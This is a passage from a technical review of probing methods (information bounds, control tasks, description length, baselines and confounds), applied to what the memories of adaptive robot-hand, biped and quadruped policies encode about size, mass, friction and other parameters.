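An R² of 0.10 therefore means at least 0.076 bits. If θ and the probe's estimate are jointly Gaussian, the estimate is on the correct side of the average with probability ½ + arcsin(√R²)/π, which makes it possible to compare the scales directly:

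| R² | Bits about θ | Accuracy on "above or below average" | Bits guaranteed by that accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 60% | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.76 | 80% | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 1.66 | 90% | 0.53 |

Simulators often draw parameters from a uniform distribution rather than a Gaussian. A uniform distribution has about 0.25 bits less entropy than a Gaussian with the same variance, so the R² formula gives a positive lower bound only when R² exceeds about 0.30. For uniform parameters, a probe that predicts probabilities for several ranges of θ gives a more useful bound.

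Accuracy is also misleading when one label is much more common. If 90% of floors are high-grip, a probe that always answers "high-grip" is 90% accurate. For such cases, *Why2Speak* recommends AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however unbalanced the labels are.

Some studies estimate mutual information without a probe, from the distances between neighbouring data points. Chamachot used both this method and a neural-network probe, and the two ranked the policies in opposite orders for friction. The nearest-neighbour method gave 0.08 bits for a transformer policy trained with an extra objective to predict the parameters, and 0.03 bits for the LSTM, whereas the probe had an R² of about zero on the transformer and 0.10 on the LSTM. The nearest-neighbour estimate is not guaranteed to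 be a lower bound, and it might be inflated if many neighbours come from the same episode and so share the same θ.

### Control tasks and description length

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much of a score comes from the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

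| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network had almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the network was much better at memorizing random ones. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy on random tags and barely changed its accuracy on real ones. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

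Selectivity also distinguished a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy did. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on identifying words.

This control does not transfer directly to adaptive policies. In language tasks, the same words appear in both the fitting and test sets, but a proper split never puts the same environment in both. If each environment is assigned a random θ, no probe of any size can beat guessing on new environments. The control then detects leaks between the two sets but does not measure the probe's capacity. Belinkov (2021) similarly notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to apply control tasks beyond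 properties of individual words.

For a policy, a better control attaches random labels to something that recurs, such as the time step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to a language model's hidden states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. The probes predict whether transplanting a state will succeed, and success is more common at early positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were detecting more than position. An equivalent control for a walking robot would shuffle friction labels among memory states from the same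 phase of the stride.

For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times and reports 1 minus the ratio of the error with the real targets to the average error with the shuffled targets. If the errors are squared and the probe trained on shuffled targets can only predict the average target, this score equals R².

Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy, but they can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests indicated the opposite. The study questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain information that helps with random labels.

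Voita and Titov instead measure how hard a probe has to work to reach its score. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the memory states, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit them. In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides fit the same probe to that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then refit the probe to all the labels sent so far, and so on:

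description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and qᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. For an adaptive policy, each block should consist of whole environments.

Suppose probes on two memories both eventually reach 80% accuracy on a balanced two-way label. Encoding each environment's label then takes 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit when the probe is guessing. The probe on the first memory reaches 80% after 100 environments, so encoding 1,000 labels takes about 100 + 900 × 0.72 = 748 bits. The probe on the second memory guesses until it has seen 800 environments, so the total is about 800 + 200 × 0.72 = 944 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but θ is much easier to find in the first memory.

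A probe on ELMo's lowest layer was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings for that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. In a separate comparison, a probe on ELMo's first contextual layer reached 97.8% accuracy with a description length of 192 kilobits, and a probe on a randomly initialized version of that layer reached 95.7% with 294 kilobits.

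A variational version explicitly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights. It requires a prior distribution over those weights, a choice that *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls seemingly arbitrary. The online version is simpler because it only requires refitting an ordinary probe to growing amounts of data.

### Baselines for a memory probe

Each baseline tests a different explanation for a high score:

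| Comparison | What it rules out if the memory probe does better |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A leak between the fitting and test sets |
| Current observation only | θ is visible at that moment without any memory |
| Fixed window of recent observations | The memory is just a short record of recent inputs |
| Untrained network given the same history | The score comes from traces that random recurrent weights preserve |
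| Policy trained without variation in θ, given the same history | The task would have produced this memory anyway |

The ideal observer provides the upper limit for all of these comparisons.

Input-only baselines can account for much of a probe's apparent success. *Why2Speak* probed a language-model policy for its eventual decision while the policy generated its reasoning. For the first 75% of the reasoning, the probe did no better than a text-only baseline, and the probe's score neared the maximum only at the end.

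The networks in a comparison must receive the same histories. An untrained network controlling a robot would probably fall immediately and collect little evidence about friction, so the comparison would exaggerate the trained network's advantage. Mikulik and colleagues avoided this problem in their bandit tasks by having the trained agent choose the actions and feeding those actions and the resulting rewards to the Bayesian agent.

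A policy trained with θ fixed doesn't need to identify θ, but its memory may still reflect θ because it has to track speed or contact for other purposes. Belinkov describes a similar experiment with language models, in which researchers removed all variation in a linguistic property from the training data, but probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting representations. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the network learned to represent the property because its task required it.

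The comparison with the current observation has a formal counterpart in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which subtracts the information in a word's context-free representation from that in its contextual representation. For a robot, the equivalent is I(θ; m) − I(θ; o), where o is the current observation. Researchers estimate this as the cross-entropy of the observation probe minus that of the memory probe. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the estimate is accurate only if both probes fall short of the correct posterior by a similar amount. A poorly fitted baseline would exaggerate the memory's advantage, so the baseline needs to be tuned as carefully as the memory probe.

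A probe fitted to the memory state can outperform even one fitted to the entire history if the network has made the information easier to extract. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that comparisons between fitted probes depend on the probes' capacity and the amount of data.

### Confounds

**The environment parameters θ affect which states the robot visits.** A robot may walk more slowly on a slippery floor, so a probe can predict friction from a memory that stores only recent speed. Recent fingertip positions can likewise reveal a block's size. Comparing a probe on the current observation with one on both the observation and the memory shows how much the memory improves the prediction.

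**Survivors differ from failures.** Suppose 500 robots walk on high-grip floors and 500 on slippery ones, and 200 of those on slippery floors fall before the researcher records their memory. If the researcher discards the fallen robots, 500 of the remaining 800 are on high-grip floors, so always answering "high-grip" is 62.5% accurate. If the researcher keeps them, a probe can label every fallen robot "slippery" and every other robot "high-grip" and be 70% accurate. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) similarly notes that damaged policies may become easier to predict because they fail in a stereotyped way.

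**Parameters are correlated.** If larger blocks are also heavier, a probe for mass may be detecting size. With a correlation of 0.8, a memory that encoded size perfectly and nothing else would still give an R² of 0.64 for mass. Drawing the parameters independently removes this correlation at the start of the episode, but failures can create a new one. If only robots with strong motors can carry heavy payloads without falling, strength and payload will be correlated among the robots that haven't fallen.

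One way to separate parameters is to change only one of them. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies, calls a feature weakly decodable if a probe works on new data from the same distribution. Strong decodability requires the probe to keep working, without refitting, after a deliberate change to the inputs that determine the feature. For example, one could change a block's mass but not its size, and check whether the probe's estimate of mass changes correctly.

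Most of the variation in a walking robot's memory may come from the phase of its stride, with friction affecting only a low-variance direction. Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight along each main direction of variation by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the total squared variation along that direction. With λ = 1, a stride direction with s² = 100 keeps 99% of its weight, but a friction direction with s² = 0.1 keeps only 9%. The probe may then miss friction even though the memory encodes it. Rescaling the memory's main directions to equal variance and tuning λ on separate environments can help.

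Gait can also inflate the score. If robots take slower strides on slippery floors, they will be at a different phase of their stride by time step 100 than robots on other floors, and the probe can predict friction from the phase alone. Recording the memory whenever the left foot lands, instead of at a fixed time step, removes this difference in phase.

**A wider test range makes it easier to tell whether a block is above or below average size.** Suppose block size can be estimated from a memory state with a normally distributed error of 1 mm (one standard deviation), and sizes are uniformly distributed around the average. If sizes range up to 1 mm either side, the estimate is on the correct side of the average 68% of the time. This rises to 80% for 2 mm either side and 90% for 4 mm. The estimate is equally precise in each case, but a smaller share of blocks are close to the average. Two studies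 are therefore comparable on this measure only if their ranges are similar relative to the error.

### A worked example

In an invented study of a walking robot, half of the environments have high-grip floors and half have slippery ones. The researchers fit linear probes to memory states from 1,000 environments and test them on states from another 1,000. They collect all the states at the same phase of the stride and before any robot has fallen.

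| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Bits guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory state, shuffled labels | 50% | 0 |
| Current observation | 66% | 0.08 |
| Last ten observations | 73% | 0.16 |
| Untrained network, same histories | 77% | 0.22 |
| Policy trained on one floor, same histories | 78% | 0.24 |
| Memory state of the adaptive policy | 80% | 0.28 |
| Ideal observer (no probe) | 92% | 0.60 |

An accuracy of 80% is 30 points better than guessing, but a probe can gain 16 of those points from the current observation alone. The recent window adds 7, the untrained network another 4, and the policy trained on one floor 1 more. Only the remaining 2 points are evidence that training on varied floors made the memory more informative about friction.

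Even that 2-point difference is uncertain. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test environments, only the adaptive policy's probe is right in 60 and only the one-floor policy's probe is right in 40. The difference of 20 in 1,000 has a standard error of about √100/1,000, or 1 point, so it is about two standard errors from zero. This standard error accounts only for the choice of test environments. Each policy came from a single training run, and another run might have given a different result, so the researchers would need to train several policies of each kind.

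The policy could still rely heavily on information about friction despite the small difference in accuracy, because an untrained network could have preserved the same information. Only an intervention on the memory can test whether the policy relies on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which probe accuracy did not reliably indicate how much a model's performance depended on the information. Training might also have made friction easier to decode without changing the final accuracy much. If the probe needed only 50 environments to reach 80% on the adaptive policy's memory but 900 to reach 77% on the untrained network's, the description lengths would differ far more than the accuracies.

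The ideal observer reached 92%, so the histories contained considerably more evidence than the linear probe recovered. Fitting a small neural network to the same memory states could help explain the gap. If it reached 90%, the memory would hold most of the missing information in a nonlinear form. If it also stopped at 80%, the policy probably discarded that information, although 1,000 environments might be too few to fit the larger probe well.

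## Object size, mass and gravity in the memory of dexterous robot hands

Andrychowicz and colleagues were testing whether their block-turning robot hand needed a memory when they found that the memory indicated the block's size. They trained three versions of the policy with every randomization switched on, then ran each ten times on the real hand. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one goal, or completed 50 rotations.

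| LSTM in the policy | LSTM in the value network | Median rotations | Mean rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 13 | 18.8 |
| No | Yes | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| No | No | 3 | 4.6 |

Giving the policy a memory raised the mean by about 14 rotations, or two and a half standard errors. But the team collected the three sets of trials at different times, and the hand often broke and behaved differently after repairs. OpenAI's next paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, shows that hardware changes can lower the median as much as removing the memory did. When the team reran the same recurrent policy on its updated equipment, the median fell from 13 rotations to 2.

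The comparison in simulation avoids this problem. The policy with memory did best there too, although the team trained only one network of each kind. When they trained without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and reached the same performance. Memory therefore seems to have helped because the environments varied, which fits the idea that the policy uses its memory to adapt.

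### Probing for four parameters

The 2019 study examined the memory in much more detail. It covered turning a block and manipulating a Rubik's cube. For the cube, an ordinary solver program worked out the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out by flipping the cube to bring a new face to the top or rotating the top face.

Both policies trained with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the range of environments as the policy improves. Training starts in a single simulation calibrated to the real hand. ADR regularly tests the policy with one parameter fixed at the edge of its current range. It moves that edge outwards if the policy averages at least 20 successes per episode, and inwards if the policy averages 10 or fewer.

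The team added the LSTM's hidden and cell states entry by entry to get 1,024 numbers. From these, a probe network with one hidden layer of 64 units predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average. The team collected memory states at steps 1, 30, 60 and 120, with each step lasting 0.08 seconds, and tested the probes on new environments. The table shows the average and range for each parameter.

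| Parameter | Block task | Rubik's cube task |
|---|---|---|
| Size (mm) | 55 (46 to 64) | 57 (49 to 66) |
| Mass (g) | 78 (23 to 179) | 90 (36 to 158) |
| Gravity (m/s²) | 9.8 (6 to 14) | 9.8 (6 to 14) |
| Simulation time step (s) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |

At step 1 the probes were little more accurate than chance. Accuracy then rose quickly, to over 80% for size but only 50% to 60% for mass.

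The accuracy for size is similar to the 2018 result, but block sizes in 2018 varied by up to 5% either side of the default, compared with about 16% for the block task in 2019. If the errors are normally distributed, 80% accuracy implies a typical error of about half the distance from the average to the edge of the range. For a 55 mm block, that is 1.4 mm in 2018 and 4.5 mm in 2019. The earlier hand's memory of size may therefore have been considerably more precise.

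The mass result is hard to interpret because the stated averages are not the midpoints of the ranges. If block masses were sampled uniformly between 23 and 179, as the paper describes, 65% of blocks would be heavier than the stated average of 78. A probe that always answered "heavier" would then be right 65% of the time on the block task and, by the same calculation, 56% on the Rubik's cube task. The near-chance scores at step 1 suggest that the labels were more balanced than this, so the sampling may have differed from the description. Without the actual share of each label, an accuracy of 50% to 60% is weak evidence that the memory contains information about mass.

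### What could produce these scores

The policy and the value network have separate LSTMs, so helping the value network estimate future reward cannot explain why the policy's memory would store a parameter. Neither LSTM was trained to predict the parameters.

Adding the two states makes it harder to tell whether the policy could act on the information immediately. Each entry of the hidden state has the same sign as the matching entry of the cell state and is never larger in magnitude, so the sum mostly reflects the cell state. The probe could therefore succeed even if the output gate kept the information out of the hidden state.

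The study's only baselines are guessing and the score at step 1. It does not probe the current observation, a window of recent observations or an untrained LSTM given the same histories. It also does not include comparisons with an ideal observer or a policy trained with the parameter fixed.

At step 60, a single observation might reveal the cube's size quite well without any memory. The policy receives noisy positions for the fingertips and the centre of the cube. When a cube lies flat on the palm, its centre is half an edge above the surface, or 23 to 32 mm for the block task's range of sizes. The spacing of the fingertips is a further clue. An observation from step 1 is a poor substitute for one from step 60 as a baseline, because the hand hasn't yet gripped the cube.

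The simulation time step has a different confound, because a probe could estimate it from how far the manipulation has progressed. After 60 policy steps, a hand with longer time steps has had more simulated time to move the cube, so it may have reached a later stage. The memory does reflect such stages. When the team plotted the states of a Rubik's cube policy over two minutes, they found groups of units that became active during particular skills, such as flipping the cube back towards the palm.

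### Why size might be easier to decode than mass

The OpenAI team suggests that the memory holds more information about the parameters that matter most to the task. Rotating a face is much harder with a larger cube but only a little harder with a heavier one. The team also found more information about mass in the block policy than in the Rubik's cube policy. They explain that the block policy tosses the block to turn it, so it must apply the right amount of force, while the Rubik's cube policy moves more deliberately to avoid knocking the faces out of alignment.

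These differences might instead come from what each hand can observe. Neither policy has force sensors, and an object in free fall accelerates at the same rate whatever its mass, so the policies can infer mass only from how the object and fingers respond when they push on each other. Tossing a block involves larger accelerations than turning it slowly, so it probably provides more evidence about mass and makes mass more useful to know. Training also randomized the strength of the hand's motors, which makes a heavy cube harder to distinguish from weak motors.

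Gravity is similarly hard to infer. The distance an object falls in one time step increases by g·Δt² with each step, where g is gravity and Δt is the length of the time step. Doubling the time step changes this increase as much as quadrupling gravity does, so the policy needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as how far its motors move the fingers in one step.

Comparing the policies with an ideal observer given the same histories would help show whether the scores for mass are low because the policies have little need to know mass or because their observations contain little information about it.

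### The eight-bin experiment

To measure size more finely than the two-way label does, the team divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins and trained a probe to give a probability for each. If all eight bins are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In new environments, the average entropy of the probe's output fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and eventually settled near 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely bins.

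The entropy curve does not establish that these probabilities approximate the policy's own posterior over size, although the paper treats them that way. The levelling off at 2 bits also does not establish that the policy stores only as much as it needs to act optimally, although the paper takes it as a sign of this.

The entropy of the probe's predictions measures its confidence, not its accuracy. A probe that picked four bins at random and gave each a probability of 1/4 would have an entropy of 2 bits, even though its predictions would contain no information about the cube. To measure information, the researchers would need the cross-entropy. The entropy curve alone doesn't establish a gain of 0.9 bits, though a gain of that size is plausible, since 80% accuracy on a two-way label already guarantees 0.28 bits and eight bins can capture finer differences.

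A simpler possible explanation for the levelling off is that the team trained this probe only on memory states from 4.8 seconds and then applied it at every other time. Suppose the memory contains a running estimate of size that is typically wrong by 4 mm at 4.8 seconds and by 2 mm at 20 seconds. The probe would have learned to spread its probabilities to allow for a 4 mm error, and it would still do so at 20 seconds. Its entropy would therefore stay the same while the memory became more accurate. Fitting a new probe at each time, as the team did for the two-way labels, would have avoided this problem.

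Even a perfectly calibrated probe may not show how uncertain the policy is. In the same example, the memory holds a single number with no indication of how reliable it is. The probe learns from its training data how often that number is wrong, so the uncertainty is in the probe's weights, not the memory. A better test would compare episodes at the same time step. If the memory represents uncertainty, the probe should be less confident in episodes where the hand has barely touched the cube, and its confidence should follow that of an ideal observer given the same histories.

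### Training diversity and decoding accuracy

The team also compared four block-turning policies trained on increasingly varied environments. ADR entropy measures this variety as the average natural logarithm of the widths of the parameter ranges. After 4.8 seconds, the probes predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Accuracy (standard error) |
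|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 68% (2.1) |
| Medium | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 75% (2.7) |
| Large | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 79% (2.2) |
| XL | Longer, with more computing power | 0.305 | 83% (1.4) |

The rise from 68% to 83% is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error in the tests. The team expected this pattern, because a policy that encounters more varied blocks benefits more from identifying the current one.

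The paper does not specify whether all four policies were tested on the same range of block sizes. It states that the ranges came from the end of ADR training, which could mean one range for all four or a separate range for each. If each policy had its own range, a policy with a wider range had an easier test.

The wider size range could account for the whole increase in the probe's accuracy. The XL policy's ADR entropy is 1.186 higher than the small policy's, so its typical range was e^1.186, or about 3.3, times as wide. Suppose both policies estimated size with the same error, equal to half the width of the small policy's range. The small policy's probe would then be right 68% of the time. If the size range widened by the typical factor of 3.3, the XL policy's probe would be right 88% of the time, which is higher than the 83% the team measured. If both policies had shared the same range,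 the increase would be much better evidence of a change in the memory.

The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from a single training run, so the later ones had both more training and more varied environments. They also differed in skill, and a more skilled hand may handle the block in ways that reveal more about its size. Running the probes on a shared set of histories would remove the differences in handling, and training separate policies for equal times on fixed parameter ranges of different widths would isolate the effect of diversity.

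### Disturbing the hand in the middle of a task

The 2019 study also tested whether the Rubik's cube policy depended on its memory. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand performed up to 50 flips in a row, and the team disturbed it after the 10th and 30th. They measured the average time and the probability of failure for each flip. A second set of trials with face rotations gave similar results.

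Without any disturbance, flips took about 4 seconds once the hand had settled, 1.6 seconds less than the first flip. This timing fits the eight-bin experiment, in which entropy fell mostly within 5 seconds. But each trial started with the cube in a random position, and the hand moves it into a better position during the first flip, so the hand could speed up without learning anything about the dynamics.

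Erasing the policy's memory left the cube, the hand and the dynamics unchanged, but the next flip took significantly longer. The hand then sped up again. The slowdown was smaller than on the first flip of the trial, probably because the cube was already well placed. The hand still almost never failed.

This is direct evidence that the policy uses its memory, but the memory contains more than environment parameters. The policy's inputs include positions but no velocities, so it needs memory to track how the cube is moving. It may also use memory to average out sensor noise or keep track of its stage in a flip. During training, its memory was empty only at the start of an episode, so emptying it in the middle of a manipulation may itself have disrupted the policy. The slowdown could come from the lost information about dynamics or from any of these other effects.

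To change the dynamics, the team redrew all the randomized parameters but left the policy's memory intact. Flips slowed and then sped up again, as before, but the hand failed more often than after a memory reset. The team suggests that the policy kept choosing actions suited to the old dynamics.

Outdated information in memory would cause failures after a sudden change in the dynamics, but the change might also cause them by itself. A secure grip may drop the cube if friction suddenly falls, whatever the policy remembers. The experiment lacked a condition that changed the dynamics and erased the memory at the same time. Erasing the memory should reduce the failures if outdated information causes them, but should make little difference or increase them if the physical change is the cause.

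The team disabled a random joint, either from the start or partway through a run of 50 flips. Hands with a joint broken from the start improved throughout the run but never matched intact hands. When a joint broke partway through, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but these hands never performed quite as well as those with a joint broken from the start. The team suggests that the policy may have stuck with what it had inferred before the break, or may simply have had at least ten fewer flips to learn about the fault.

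The decline in failures is weaker evidence of adaptation than it appears. Suppose the policy never adapts, and half of the possible breaks make the hand fail on 20% of flips while the other half make it fail on 2%. The average failure rate is 11% on the first flip. After ten flips, most of the hands with the worse breaks have dropped out, and the failure rate among the remaining hands is about 4%, even though no individual hand has improved.

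To avoid this problem, the team measured speed only in trials that completed all 50 flips, so every average covers the same environments. Hands with a broken joint got faster on this measure too. The improvement continued well beyond the first few flips, so the cube's starting position is unlikely to explain it, and gradual learning about the fault is a better explanation.

None of these tests links the hand's behaviour to a parameter that the probes decoded. Erasing the memory removes everything in it, and redrawing the dynamics changes size, mass, friction and other parameters at once. The tests show that memory matters to the hand's performance, but the policy might use other information in memory and not the size estimate.

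The team also noticed that the real robot hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial or after being stuck on a face rotation for a while. They suspected that after several seconds with a nearly stationary cube, the memory had lost information needed for flips. They did not measure this, but probing the memory for size and mass before and after a long pause would be a useful experiment.

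### Hands that work by touch

Later robot hands often have no camera or motion capture to locate the object. *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) trains a student network, which receives only recent sensor readings, to learn from a teacher that received the object's true properties. A probe that found size or mass in the student's output would mainly confirm that this training had worked. In the policies for OpenAI's robot hands, any such information had to emerge from training on reward.

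The hand built by Qi and colleagues detected contact indirectly through joint control error, the gap between a joint's commanded and actual positions. A heavy object makes this gap larger. But *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) points out that the error reflects only the net effect on the motor, so it is hard to tell how far from the joint the force acts. For example, a 100 g weight 6 cm from a joint produces the same torque as a 200 g weight 3 cm away. Very light objects, such as a 30 g ball, may barely register. A probe might therefore fail to find mass in the memory of such a hand because the policy could not infer it from the joint readings.

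Without a camera, the object's changing position is also hidden, so the memory has to track it as well as constants such as mass. In *No Eyes, No Problem* (2026), for example, a hand rotates two balls around each other using only joint sensing and touch sensors that register contact or no contact.

Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, probed a blind hand for both kinds of information. The hand supports a 50 g plate on four fingertips and has to keep a ball balanced on top. Its policy feeds joint angles, its previous actions, and the force and location of each contact into a recurrent layer with 256 units. On the real hand, the policy kept balls on the plate for 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a policy without touch and 9.4 seconds for a human expert.

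Pan and colleagues fitted linear probes to memory states from 1,000 simulated five-second trajectories and tested them on another 100. The probes predicted the ball's position along the plate's two axes with R² of 0.76 and 0.62, but its velocity with only 0.23 and 0.15. Velocity was relevant to the task because the reward penalized fast movement of the ball relative to the plate. The low scores may mean that the noisy touch readings contained little information about velocity, as Pan and colleagues suggest, or that the memory encodes it nonlinearly. They also suggest that the policy may react to the ball's immediate state more than it anticipates where the ball will go.

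For mass, Pan and colleagues used balls of 50, 150 and 250 g and recorded 100 trajectories with each. They reduced the memory states to their two main directions of variation and plotted them, rather than fitting a probe. The states gradually separated into three clusters, one for each mass. They measured the separation with the silhouette coefficient, which is higher when points are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster. They conclude that the memory came to encode mass as a by-product of learning the task.

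Since the method finds the directions of variation without using the mass labels, it cannot overfit to them as a probe might. It also shows that mass has a large effect on the memory. But the policy's inputs include contact force, which depends directly on weight. The plate and ball together weigh about 100, 200 or 300 g in the three conditions, so the sum of the fingertip forces at a single moment would largely identify the ball. One fingertip touches the plate outside its sensor area, so the sum is incomplete but still informative.

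The gradual separation could come from the policy accumulating evidence about mass, or from the balancing itself. Each ball starts at a random position up to 5 cm from the centre of the plate along each axis, and these differences may account for most of the variation in memory early in a trajectory. As the hand brings the balls towards the centre, the differences shrink, and the effect of mass would become easier to see even if the memory contained no more information about mass than before.

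The policy needs the ball's mass to work out its position from the forces, because a 100 g ball 4 cm from the centre unbalances the plate as much as a 200 g ball 2 cm away. But it could estimate the mass from the current forces without storing it. Plotting the raw inputs in the same way, along with the states of an untrained network given those inputs, would show how much of the clustering comes from the touch sensors and how much from training.

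## Friction, mass and balance in the memory of walking robots and arms

In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) probed policies trained with and without randomization, a comparison missing from the studies of robot hands. Their robot was Cassie, a two-legged machine made by Agility Robotics. The policy was an LSTM with two layers of 128 units. It received a desired speed, a clock signal and sensor estimates of the robot's posture and joint motion, and it set ten motor targets every 30 milliseconds.

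For the randomized version, the simulator drew 61 parameters at the start of each episode. Three set the position of the pelvis's centre of mass, which could vary by 31 cm from front to back, 14 cm from side to side and 8 cm vertically. The rest scaled joint damping by 0.5 to 1.5 and joint mass by 0.7 to 1.3. Neither the policy nor the value network received any of these parameters. The table shows how long the robot kept walking, averaged over ten networks of each kind, with trials cut off at 40 seconds.

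| Policy | In simulation, ten sets of parameters | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomized training | 40.0 s | 40 s |
| LSTM, no randomization | 23.5 s | 11.7 s |
| Memoryless, randomized training | 22.1 s | Too shaky to run |
| Memoryless, no randomization | 14.8 s | 12.3 s |

Memory clearly helped when the dynamics varied. To find out what the memory held, the team collected 40,000 memory states from each policy they tested, trained a decoder network to predict the environment parameters from them, and scored it on another 10,000 states.

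For most parameters, the decoder did no better with an LSTM trained with randomization than with one trained without it. It could make rough guesses from either, which Siekmann and colleagues attribute to the way any recurrent network compresses its history. The exception was the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, for which the decoder's average error was 62.4% with the LSTM trained without randomization and 30.8% with the one trained with it.

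The unrandomized LSTM is a more demanding baseline than an untrained network because it also learned to walk. But its training did not require it to infer the centre of mass, which never changed. If the randomized LSTM's memory is more informative about the centre of mass, varied training is the likely cause.

Two details weaken the comparison. The LSTM trained without randomization fell within two seconds on four of the ten parameter sets. If each policy generated its own memory states, this LSTM's decoder had shorter and messier histories to learn from. The paper also does not state whether the team kept all states from an episode on the same side of the split. At the 300 steps per episode used in training, 50,000 states would come from only about 170 episodes. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), which probes a robot arm's policy for the centre of mass of a bar, avoids this problem by taking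 one memory state per trajectory.

The decoder's errors in millimetres are harder to make sense of. Siekmann and colleagues report 1.77 mm with randomization and 2.99 mm without. Always guessing the midpoint of the 31 cm range gives an average error of about 78 mm, so 2.99 mm would be almost perfect decoding from a network that never needed the parameter. It would also match the 62.4% error only for an offset of about 4.8 mm, and just 3% of the range lies within 5 mm of the origin. Offsets near zero inflate percentage errors, which may account for some of the mismatch. The units may also be wrong, since errors of 1.77 and 2.99 cm would suit the range better. The randomized LSTM has the lower error on both measures, but neither is a reliable guide to how precise its memory was.

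Siekmann and colleagues suggest that joint damping and mass were not important enough to infer, so the policies learned to be robust to them. The front-to-back range was too wide for the policies to learn to be robust to it. This is plausible, but damping and mass may also have been hard to infer, because dozens of joint parameters affect the same leg movements. Even an ideal observer might not have separated them. One way to tell these explanations apart is to give a policy the true parameters and measure how much better it walks.

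### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained such a policy for the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, as part of a method called rapid motor adaptation. It has a teacher that sees the parameters and a student that has to estimate what the teacher knew:

1. An encoder network compresses 17 parameters into a code z of eight numbers. The parameters are the payload's mass and position (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, friction and the local height of the terrain.
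2. A memoryless policy receives z along with the robot's current state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, over 1.2 billion simulated steps.
3. A student network receives the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It learns to output an estimate ẑ that minimizes ‖ẑ − z‖².
4. While the student trains, the policy walks using ẑ instead of z. The student therefore learns from the stumbles that its own errors cause, as well as from smooth walking.
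5. On the real robot, the student updates ẑ ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second, with no access to the true parameters.

Kumar and colleagues tested the result in simulation on parameter ranges slightly wider than those used in training, redrawing the parameters about once a second.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Teacher with the true parameters | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
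| Robust policy with no parameters or history | 62.4% |
| Student trained to predict the 17 parameters themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the student switched off | 52.1% |

The teacher outperforms the robust policy by 13.8 points, which is a direct estimate of the value of knowing these parameters, and the student recovers about four fifths of that gap. The robot succeeds less often with a student that predicts the parameters themselves than with the robust policy, which makes no estimate. Kumar and colleagues argue that identifying the parameters exactly is difficult and unnecessary, since some of them have the same effect on the robot's motion and the policy only needs enough information to adjust its behaviour.

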